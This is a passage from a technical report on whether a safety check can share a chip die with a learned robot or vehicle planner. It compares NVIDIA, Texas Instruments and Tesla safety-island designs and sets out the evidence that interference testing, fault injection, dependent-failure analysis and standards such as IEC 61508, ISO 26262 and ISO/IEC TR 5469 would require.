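Some reports can also get lost. On Orin, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting*, only software reports uncorrected errors on PCIe, the connection to devices such as fast storage. If the main processor's operating system has crashed, it may never send the report. For two types of flash storage, the reporting queue holds only one error, so a minor error can cause the loss of a critical one that follows it. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from that storage as critical, which is safe for the arm but would cause unnecessary stops.

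The microcontroller therefore shouldn't treat the absence of an error report as evidence that the chip is working. On Thor, the error handler can also send the microcontroller a status message at regular intervals, so a missing message is itself a warning.

Nothing in this chain reports an error if a planner on healthy hardware swings the arm towards a person. The builder still has to write the check that compares the distance to the person with the stopping distance, and connect that check to the gate.

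On the industrial version of Orin, the external microcontroller performs the final check. NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components* explains that the island raises a signal when safety is compromised and the microcontroller takes the appropriate action. According to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*, the microcontroller is always on and directly controls Orin's power pins and the enable pins of the power supply. It can therefore switch off an SoC that no longer responds.

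The microcontroller isn't fully independent on the developer kit, because a board management controller that runs Linux can reset it and install new software on it. A fault in that controller, or an attack on it, could disable the chip that supervises everything else. A robot maker should disconnect the controller's access to the microcontroller in the finished machine or make the microcontroller accept only signed software.

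The developer kit also has two emergency-stop inputs. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Features*, pressing a button connected to either one powers off the kit. This stops the arm only if the gate cuts motor power when it no longer receives permission from the kit.

### Who can run code on NVIDIA's island

NVIDIA presents the Orin island as spare capacity for customers. It offers about 10 billion instructions per second at ASIL D for functions such as vehicle control, to reduce the load on the external microcontroller.

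Buyers of the Thor developer kit for cars can't use the island this way. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Does Drive AGX Thor supports user-programmable R-Cores*, arqam.gadit posted a table that listed the island as closed to users and running only NVIDIA's firmware. NVIDIA's staff replied that the table looked right. They said NVIDIA supports customer applications only on Linux and QNX, a commercial real-time operating system, and recommended QNX for safety.

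Following that advice puts the check on the main processor, where it shares caches and main memory with the planner. NVIDIA claims only ASIL B for random faults on Thor's main processor. The developer's timing measurements would also be of little use for predicting timing on the island, which has different cores and private memory.

The restriction probably doesn't apply to every carmaker, because NVIDIA expects its customers to write the island's error handler. Access seems to depend on the business relationship. In *Programming on Safety Island*, johannes.gehring asked for a programming guide he couldn't open, and NVIDIA told him to contact his representative. A robot builder should find out whether it can get access before designing a check around the island.

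The available safety features also depend on the product line. In the forum thread *Function Safety*, NVIDIA explained that commercial Jetson AGX Orin modules don't have the functional-safety elements enabled, and pointed to IGX instead. In *Functional safety (SIL Levels) plans for Jetson AGX Orin beyond automotive*, a reply recommends the DRIVE version to anyone who needs safety features and a certificate. Both answers concern Orin, so the maker of the factory arm has to ask whether its Jetson AGX Thor has these elements enabled. In its June 2026 brief for IGX Thor, NVIDIA places the safety microcontroller on the carrier board, not on the Jetson module, so a builder who buys only the module has to add the microcontroller.

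IGX customers get more help, including a safety manual, an analysis of the chip's failure modes and an inspection report by TÜV Rheinland, a testing company. The February edition of the same NVIDIA brief includes example designs that divide the work between the microcontroller, the island and the main processor. NVIDIA also provides a connection to safety sensors and actuators, but describes it as a base on which safety protocols such as PROFIsafe can run. The builder is still responsible for the complete path from sensor to motor.

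### Texas Instruments: a microcontroller inside the SoC

Jacinto 7 is a family of SoCs for cars and industrial machines. Each has a "microcontroller island" with a pair of Cortex-R5F cores that can run in lockstep. Customers can also configure the pair as two separate cores, but then there is no comparator to catch errors.

Texas Instruments' *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022) makes different claims for different parts of the chip:

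| Part of the chip | Systematic faults (design mistakes) | Random hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller island | ASIL D / SIL 3 | ASIL D / SIL 3 |
| Main domain, the rest of the SoC | ASIL D / SIL 3 | up to ASIL B / SIL 2 |

The higher level applies to the whole chip only for systematic faults. For the random-fault levels, Texas Instruments assumes that the customer uses enough of the hardware diagnostics, adds the recommended software and system diagnostics, and follows the "assumptions of use", its list of what it assumes about the finished product.

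If the arm's check runs on the island but the scanner's data arrive through the main domain, the designer can't apply the island's SIL 3 to the whole path, because a safety function can usually be rated no higher than its weakest necessary part. If the scanner added a checksum, a counter and an age limit to its data, the check could reject scans that the main domain had corrupted or delayed. Connecting the scanner to one of the island's own inputs would be simpler, if the scanner's data rate allows it.

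According to Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022), the island has its own voltage, clock and reset, and keeps working if the main domain crashes, hangs or needs a reset. Firewalls control access to its memory and peripherals. "Isolation gaskets" connect the island to resources it shares with less critical parts, and are meant to tolerate faults there. They presumably protect the island from transfers that never finish, as the AXI4 monitor by Liang and colleagues does, but Texas Instruments doesn't give a time limit.

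An island that survives a crash of the main domain is more useful to a car than a circuit that can only cut the power, because the island could run a fallback controller. To steer the car to a stop, that controller would need sensor data that don't depend on the main domain.

Some versions have an extended island with more cores and peripherals, and with access to main memory at up to ASIL D for safety programs whose data don't fit on the chip. The rating covers whether the data are correct but not how soon they arrive.

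In its public overview, Texas Instruments describes the island as a safety microcontroller inside the SoC and doesn't call for a second one outside it. The island still relies on other chips. In a guide by Texas Instruments (2021) to the power chips for two Jacinto 7 processors, different regulators supply the island and the main domain. The power chips also contain a watchdog, monitor the island's error signal and can reset the processor. They can optionally monitor the main domain's error signal too, but this requires a free pin on the power chip and software has to turn it on.

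Texas Instruments states this assumption more openly for related processors. For the AM243x and AM64x families, Texas Instruments (2023) assumes that the power supply or another external device can detect a processor that no longer responds, and names a power chip with a watchdog as a common solution. For the AM62x, Texas Instruments (2023) places requirements on the external power supply and voltage monitor. These families differ from Jacinto 7, so their assumptions can't replace its safety manual, but they also rely on hardware outside the processor.

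A watchdog is a much weaker supervisor than a microcontroller because it can't detect a wrong decision that arrives on time. It usually responds to a fault with a reset, which works for the arm as long as the gate cuts power in the meantime. In a moving car, resetting the whole processor would also interrupt the fallback controller.

Like many chip makers, Texas Instruments develops its SoCs as "safety elements out of context", meaning that it designs them for assumed requirements because it doesn't know which machine they will go into. Its *Hardware Collateral* lists the documents a customer uses, including a safety manual, a report with failure rates in FIT and an analysis of failure modes that the customer can adapt. The public overview gives only the ASIL and SIL levels, not the failure rates.

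### The three designs compared

| Question | Tesla, 2019 | NVIDIA Orin and Thor | Texas Instruments Jacinto 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which processor has the last word? | Lockstep cores on the SoCs, after the two plans agree | External microcontroller on DRIVE and IGX, informed by the island | The island's cores, though a power chip can reset the processor |
| What do the on-die safety cores share with the accelerator? | Die and package; private memory, clock or supply not documented | Die, package, bootloader and any data in main memory | Die, package and any data in main memory |
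| What is off the die? | A second SoC with its own supply and memory | A safety microcontroller | Power chips with a watchdog |
| What must the customer add? | Nothing, as Tesla builds the whole car | The error handler, the movement check and the link to the actuators | The movement check, diagnostics and external monitoring |
| Public claims for random faults | None | Orin island ASIL D; Thor ASIL B or SIL 2, with SIL 3 for its island | Island ASIL D or SIL 3; main domain up to ASIL B or SIL 2 |
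| Published response bound under full accelerator load | None | None | None |

The final check is slightly different in each design. Tesla's cores evaluate a driving plan, NVIDIA's microcontroller responds to reported faults, and the Texas Instruments island runs the customer's safety program. Only Tesla's documents describe a complete decision about whether the machine may move, but they give the least detail about how the cores that make this decision are isolated.

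The three designs are good evidence that the industry accepts safety processors on the accelerator's die. Tesla has driven cars with such chips since 2019, and NVIDIA and Texas Instruments sell theirs to manufacturers that need safety certificates. But none of the designs relies on the die alone. A robot maker that cites one of these chips as a precedent also has to adopt the parts around it and meet the chipmaker's assumptions of use.

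None of the documents gives an upper bound or a measured worst case for the safety processor's response time while the accelerators use as much memory bandwidth as they can. Gurkaynak and colleagues published interference tests of their research chip, but not of its safety cores. A confidential safety manual may contain more, but it can't give the complete bound, because the manufacturer doesn't know the customer's program, sensor or brakes.

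The missing times can matter even when the island is fast. Suppose the island in the factory arm refuses a movement at once, but the external microcontroller that controls the gate reads the island's messages only every 10 milliseconds. The refusal can go unread for almost 10 milliseconds, which raises the total response from 200 to about 210 milliseconds and the distance a person walks from 320 to about 336 millimetres. If the microcontroller reacts to a dedicated pin instead, most of that delay disappears.

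The robot maker therefore has to establish the response time itself, with its own program, the real planner and the finished board.

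## The argument for sharing a die and the evidence each premise needs

Even a carefully measured response time supports only part of the claim that the arm's check can share a die with the planner. The full claim needs six premises:

1. Every command that can move the machine passes through the gate.
2. The gate passes or blocks each command in time, whatever the planner does.
3. No planner fault can alter the permission path undetected.
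4. Physical faults that disable both sides are rare enough, or hardware outside the die catches them.
5. The machine can reach its safe state without the planner.
6. Premises 1 to 5 stay true after updates.

If all six premises hold and the check enforces the right rule, a dangerous proposal from the planner leads to the safe state instead of an injury.

Strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another, because the failure rates add. Suppose the arm has to stay below 100 dangerous failures per billion hours (100 FIT), the limit for SIL 3. If late decisions alone cause 150, the arm misses its target even if nothing else fails.

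### Routes around the gate

Premise 1 claims that no path bypasses the gate, which is hard to show by testing the gate itself. The gate may block a million bad commands while a forgotten debug port still connects directly to the motor drive.

Engineers can instead work backwards from the motor. They list every signal that can turn the joint, release its brake or raise its speed limit, then every register that controls such a signal, then every initiator on the chip that might write to those registers. A test program attempts each forbidden write and checks that the firewall rejects it. Twelve initiators and 40 registers give 480 attempts, few enough to repeat for every software release. The test should also run during start-up, after a partial reset and during a firmware update, because a firewall may let everything through until trusted code has set its rules.

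The list comes from the chip's documentation, so if the manual omits a small power-management processor that can write to the bus controller, the test will omit it too. The manufacturer can confirm the full list in writing, but a gate outside the SoC gives stronger evidence. If the motor's power depends on one wire from an external microcontroller, the board's circuit diagram shows everything that can drive that wire.

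### Finding the interference channels

For premise 2, the US and European aviation regulators have published a method that is free to read. It appears in the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193, 2024) and EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which are nearly identical. Both apply to aircraft equipment in which at least one program or hardware item has development assurance level A, B or C, on a scale from A (strictest) to E. Neither document is mandatory, but an alternative to EASA's method needs the agency's approval and must ensure an equivalent level of safety.

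Both define an interference channel as a property of the platform that may cause interference between programs or tasks. The definition covers shared memory and caches, and also less obvious channels, such as an interconnect that changes the order of requests. At the strictest levels, the developer has to:

- record the settings that affect timing, such as active cores, clock frequencies, cache allocation and interconnect priorities;
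- identify the interference channels, choose a remedy for each and verify that it works;
- allocate the chip's resources and verify that total demand never exceeds them, even in the worst case;
- verify that every program works correctly and has time to finish while all the others run.

A channel that can't affect the software in its final configuration needs no remedy. If the arm's check keeps its data in a scratchpad that only its own core can reach, the developer only needs to document that. The laser scan's route needs a remedy because the GPU uses the same memory. The clock also needs one if energy-saving features can slow it down.

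The developer may then establish the check's worst-case execution time by testing it without the other programs if the platform has what the FAA calls robust partitioning, or if other measures keep interference with the check under control. Robust partitioning means that no program can contaminate another's storage, take more than its share of resources or processor time, or harm another when its own hardware fails. Without either, the developer has to work out the time by analysis and confirm it on the real processor with all the software running.

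The guidance exempts cores linked only by conventional avionics data buses, and it includes graphics processors controlled by another core in this category. The exemption doesn't cover links through shared memory, a shared cache or the chip's interconnect, so it doesn't apply to a planner's GPU on a chip like Thor, which shares main memory with the CPU. The FAA also wants developers to consider hardware that accesses shared resources independently. A robot builder who exempted such a GPU would leave the main source of delay out of the analysis.

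### Traffic worse than any planner

The hardest objection to premise 2 is that nobody knows the worst traffic a learned planner can produce. Engineers can avoid having to know by testing with traffic generators, small programs that load one shared resource as heavily as the hardware permits. For the arm, such a test could proceed as follows:

1. Run the check alone, with empty caches, and record its longest time.
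2. Add one generator at a time. One streams data, another sends long writes, and a third keeps requesting different rows of the memory bank that holds the scan.
3. Run the generators together, including some on the GPU, because CPU cores may be unable to match its traffic.
4. Shift the generators' start times, so that their bursts hit the check at different points.
5. Replace the generators with the real planner.

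If the planner delays the check more than the generators did, the engineers have missed a channel. They need to run the tests on the finished board because, as the FAA points out, a simulation of a processor's proprietary internals is less likely to be representative.

Generators can find long delays but can't prove that a longer one is impossible. The bound therefore has to be calculated from enforced limits, and the tests check whether any measured delay exceeds it. If the calculated bound is 2.52 milliseconds, a longest measured delay of 1.9 milliseconds is consistent with it, but a single run of 2.6 milliseconds would show that the calculation left something out.

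Because the arm's permission expires, the arm needs this evidence mainly for the timer, the gate and the path that carries the scan to the check. A drone or a car also needs it for the fallback controller.

### Fault injection and its limit

Premise 3 is about wrong data and settings. To test it, engineers cause faults on purpose and compare the permission path's behaviour with that of an undisturbed run. They can make the planner's code write outside its memory, send malformed proposals, stop halfway through a transfer or crash the operating system. They can also flip bits in the hardware. Each fault either has no effect on the path, triggers a detection mechanism or changes the path's behaviour without being detected. Only the last outcome counts as an escape.

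Liang and colleagues injected 1.2 million faults to test their interconnect monitor, and none escaped within the class of faults it is built to detect. Zero escapes doesn't mean that the chance of an escape is zero. If each trial has the same chance *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that would still produce such a clean result 5 per cent of the time:

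(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 1.2 million trials, the limit is about 2.5 in a million. That number is easy to misuse, for several reasons.

- **Trials may not be independent.** If all the injections hit the same 1,000 moments of one test program, the campaign may contain little more information than 1,000 trials. The limit would then be 0.3 per cent.
- **Most faults do nothing.** A fault without any visible effect can't escape, so it says little about the faults that matter. If only 3 per cent of the injections had caused a fault that the monitor can detect, the useful sample would be 36,000, and the limit for such faults would be 83 in a million.
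- **Some faults don't count.** The limit doesn't apply to silent data corruption, which the monitor can't detect.
- **The sample may not match reality.** Engineers usually choose a bit and a moment at random, whereas real faults also come from heat, ageing and bad supply voltages.

The mismatch between injected and real faults can matter most. Suppose the chip's real fault rate is 2,000 FIT. An escape rate of 2.5 in a million then gives 0.005 FIT of escapes. But suppose 1 per cent of real faults are of a kind that nobody injected, which another million trials of the same kind would not reveal. If all of those faults escape, they add 20 FIT, or 4,000 times as much.

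A better fault-injection campaign draws its faults from a list of physical causes, weights each by its estimated rate, and disturbs the real board where possible, for example by lowering its supply voltage. Engineers should report results separately for each kind of fault, because in a combined result a million easy bit flips could obscure failures on ten difficult voltage dips.

Software bugs need another kind of evidence because they don't occur at random. A buggy planner may write to the same wrong address every time it sees a certain image, so the firewall has to reject writes to every address outside the planner's region, even if such writes are rare in tests. A firewall has few enough rules that an automated proof can cover every address, and fault injection can then test whether the hardware follows the proven rules.

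The same arithmetic limits timing tests. If a check finishes on time in a million independent runs, its chance of being late could still be 3 in a million. At 100 runs per second, that would be one late check every 56 minutes on average. Showing that the chance is below one in a billion would take 3 billion runs, or about 347 days on one board, and the planner could not change during that time.

### Dependent-failure analysis

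For premise 4, the car industry uses dependent-failure analysis. Two failures are dependent if the chance that both occur is not the product of their separate chances. Dependent failures include cascading and common-cause failures. Part 9 of ISO 26262 sets out the analysis, and Part 11 adds guidance for chips. ISO sells both parts, so they are less freely available to builders than the aviation guidance.

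Applied to the arm, the analysis goes through these steps:

1. State which elements have to be independent. These include the planner and the permission path, and also the path and any monitor that is supposed to detect its failures.
2. List everything that could defeat that independence, such as shared resources, a common environment, shared design or manufacturing mistakes, and routes by which a fault can spread.
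3. Work out what each cause would do to both elements, and whether the arm would stop or keep moving.
4. Name a measure that prevents or detects the dangerous cases, and show that it still works while the shared cause is present.
5. Collect evidence for each measure, or add another measure if the evidence is missing.

Suppose the chip reads its voltage settings from one small permanent memory at start-up, and a flaw in that memory sets the supplies of both the GPU and the safety island too low. The on-die voltage monitor raises no alarm, because it reads its alarm threshold from the same memory. The designer finds this at the fourth step of the analysis and adds a voltage monitor outside the die with its own fixed threshold.

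The result is mainly a reasoned list that shows whether someone has considered each cause. It doesn't provide a failure rate, which β<sub>IC</sub>, the IEC 61508 factor for failures common to two channels, is meant to do. A builder who needs a rate must combine the list with failure data for the chip.

The builder also depends on the manufacturer for most of the list. According to *Navigating ISO 26262 Part 11* (2026), an article by Arteris, which sells on-chip interconnects, Part 11 addresses this divided responsibility by encouraging manufacturers to document their assumptions, the safety mechanisms and the limitations that customers need to consider. Arteris also stresses that decisions about memory and interconnect affect how far faults spread. Those decisions are fixed once the chip is made, so a builder who then finds a weak boundary can't redesign it.

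The builder should therefore ask for the dependent-failure analysis itself and for the opinion of an independent assessor who has seen the layout. Each of the manufacturer's assumptions becomes a requirement on the machine. For example, if the manufacturer assumes that an external chip will cut the power within 10 milliseconds, the builder has to add that chip and measure how fast it reacts. If the manufacturer won't share the analysis, the builder should treat the whole die as one unit, as Kopetz does, and rely on hardware outside it to catch its failures.

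### Stopping without the planner

To test premise 5, engineers have to switch the planner off and check that the arm stops from the highest speed, the heaviest load and the most awkward position that the gate permits, with its brake as worn as maintenance rules allow. They have to test these extremes because the planner chooses the state from which the arm has to stop, and a faulty planner may choose one that they never tried.

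The engineers should also disable more than the planner's program. They can hold the GPU in reset, crash the main operating system and cut power to the SoC, each in the middle of a fast movement. If the arm stops more slowly in any of these tests than in a normal stop, the permission path depends on something on the planner's side.

By the same formula as before, even 300 successful stops show only that the chance of a failed stop is probably below 1 per cent. Nobody can stop an arm often enough to prove that its brake almost never fails, so this part of the case needs the manufacturer's failure data and regular brake tests.

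The problem is harder for a drone or car because its fallback controller needs information to act on. The fallback may have its own processor but still get its position, map or camera calibration from software on the planner's side. The builder has to trace each input to its source, then fly or drive the machine on the fallback alone, with the planner's side powered off.

### Evidence that outlives an update

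A robot maker may replace the planner many times during a robot's life. Premise 6 fails if each new planner invalidates the evidence for the other five premises without anyone noticing.

| Change | Evidence that may lapse |
|---|---|
| New planner model | Delays, voltage dips and temperatures measured only with the old model |
| New GPU driver or firmware | The same measurements, and the tests for forbidden writes if the driver has access to protection settings |
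| New traffic, cache or clock settings | The calculated bound and every timing test |
| New version of the check | Its execution time, its fault-injection results and any proof of its logic |
| New revision of the chip | The dependent-failure analysis and everything measured on the old revision |

Suppose the check took at most 1.4 milliseconds when it ran alongside the old planner, and the maker added a 20 per cent margin and claimed a bound of 1.7 milliseconds. A new planner moves more data, and the check now takes up to 2.1 milliseconds. The claimed bound is now wrong, even though the maker changed nothing in the permission path.

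Enforced bandwidth budgets avoid this. The earlier bound of 2.52 milliseconds depends on the other initiators' budgets and the length of the budget period, not on any property of the planner. A new planner that moves twice as much data has to wait when it reaches its budget. The arm may then move less smoothly, but the check's bound doesn't change. The bound holds only if the budget also applies to the GPU and allows for the slowest memory access pattern.

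The same reasoning applies to electrical and thermal tests. Engineers can replace the current planner with a GPU program designed to draw as much power as the chip's locked power limit allows, and switch that program on and off abruptly. The results are then likely to apply to later planners too.

All of this depends on settings that an update can't change. The start-up code that sets and locks the firewall rules should do the same for budgets, cache partitions and clock limits. It should also read all of these settings back and compare them with a signed list before it starts the planner and allows the gate to open. To test the locks, engineers try to change each setting from the planner's side with the highest privilege software there can obtain. If the chip can't lock one of the settings, the safety island can keep rereading it, but the time between readings adds to the fault detection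 time.

The aviation guidance supports this approach but doesn't describe it for learned planners. Under the FAA's definition of robust time partitioning, a program must stay within its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or all busy. Evidence that a program meets this requirement doesn't depend on which programs run on the other cores. Without such partitioning or another remedy, the developer has to test with all the software in its final configuration, which changes with each new planner.

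If nothing on the chip is above level C and the safety analysis doesn't call for robust partitioning, developers may skip the interference analysis and test all the software together. In the consultation that EASA (2020) held on the draft, one commenter warned that later modifications may require tests on the real processor that the developer didn't perform for the first approval. The commenter wanted the text to say so, so that less experienced developers wouldn't be surprised. A robot maker that expects frequent updates should do the analysis at the start.

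### What the standards require

The main documents call for some form of independence for the check, and the developer must argue that a design achieves it. None of them requires a separate chip outright.

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Sufficient independence between safety functions and other functions; otherwise the shared hardware and software all count as safety-related | How to show this for a safety island beside a large accelerator |
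| ISO 26262 | Freedom from interference between elements with different ASILs, or the highest ASIL for all of them | A general figure for how much dependence is acceptable |
| FAA and EASA guidance | Verified remedies for interference channels, and fail-safe handling of processor failures at levels A and B | Tasks that move between cores while running, and cores that run several threads at once |
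| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing binding, but it describes segregation as a way to keep AI from affecting a safety function | How much segregation is enough |

The FAA and EASA come closest to requiring separation when they discuss safety nets, which protect a system in which some part is expected to misbehave. A safety net has to be independent of whatever misbehaves, so a safety island on the same die doesn't qualify if the whole processor might fail. But the guidance only suggests putting a safety net outside the processor, and a developer may handle the failures another way.

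Authorities have accepted arguments for sharing a processor. The first avionics system to run software of mixed criticality on several cores under a real-time operating system was certified in 2021, according to *CAST-32A*, a wiki article about the position paper that preceded the two aviation documents. This certification is a useful precedent for conventional software, but it doesn't show that an authority would accept a learned planner on the same chip.

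None of the four specifies a test load for an AI accelerator, so a builder who follows them still has to decide how heavily to load the GPU during testing.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, deals with AI directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. It sorts AI by how it relates to the safety function:

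- Level A covers AI that runs in the safety-related system.
- Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop that system.
- Level C covers AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

A second scale describes how well engineers can assess the AI. Class I fits existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known methods that are sufficient. A large learned planner probably belongs in class III. At level D, the class doesn't matter, because the existing standards apply to the safety function and even a model that keeps learning during operation is acceptable. At level C, no known method reduces the risk of a class III model sufficiently. The case for the arm therefore depends heavily on its planner's level.

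The builder would naturally choose level D, but the technical report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and every dangerous movement the planner proposes makes the check act. The builder can reply that the check examines every movement and that its failure rate already assumes a dangerous proposal could come at any moment. More bad proposals would then cause more stops without making the check less adequate. This reply is good for the arm if the check was designed for constant demand, but weaker if the planner triggers a safety system every day that was designed to act once a year.

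Classification already varies in practice. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes AI that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act before the automatic emergency shutdown has to. That would reduce the demand on the shutdown, which resembles the example for level C, but Flehmig and colleagues class their system as level D because the shutdown runs independently on a conventional safety controller, although it may receive the same sensor data as the AI. The case for classing the arm's planner as level D is weaker because the planner commands the movement itself and shares a die with the check.

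The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a sandbox or a hypervisor as an example of segregation for level D. On a shared chip, a hypervisor does not separate the power supply and may not separate the GPU's memory traffic, so a builder should combine it with other measures. The text also notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI, which is another reason to keep the learned model out of the check.

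A more binding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being written to build on the technical report in three parts, with requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says it is needed because the existing general standards don't comprehensively cover safety-critical AI. According to another BSI notice, a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it.

Its planned scope includes the arrangement in the arm. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part, lists non-AI safety functions that keep a system with AI safe. It also says developers should use the document with the applicable functional safety standards, so the document won't replace IEC 61508 or ISO 26262.

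ISO/IEC TS 22440 is not finished. The project entry for its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October 2026. NVIDIA already lists it among the standards that its safety guidance for IGX Thor addresses. Until ISO and IEC publish the final text, any such reference can only be to a draft, and a buyer should ask which one.
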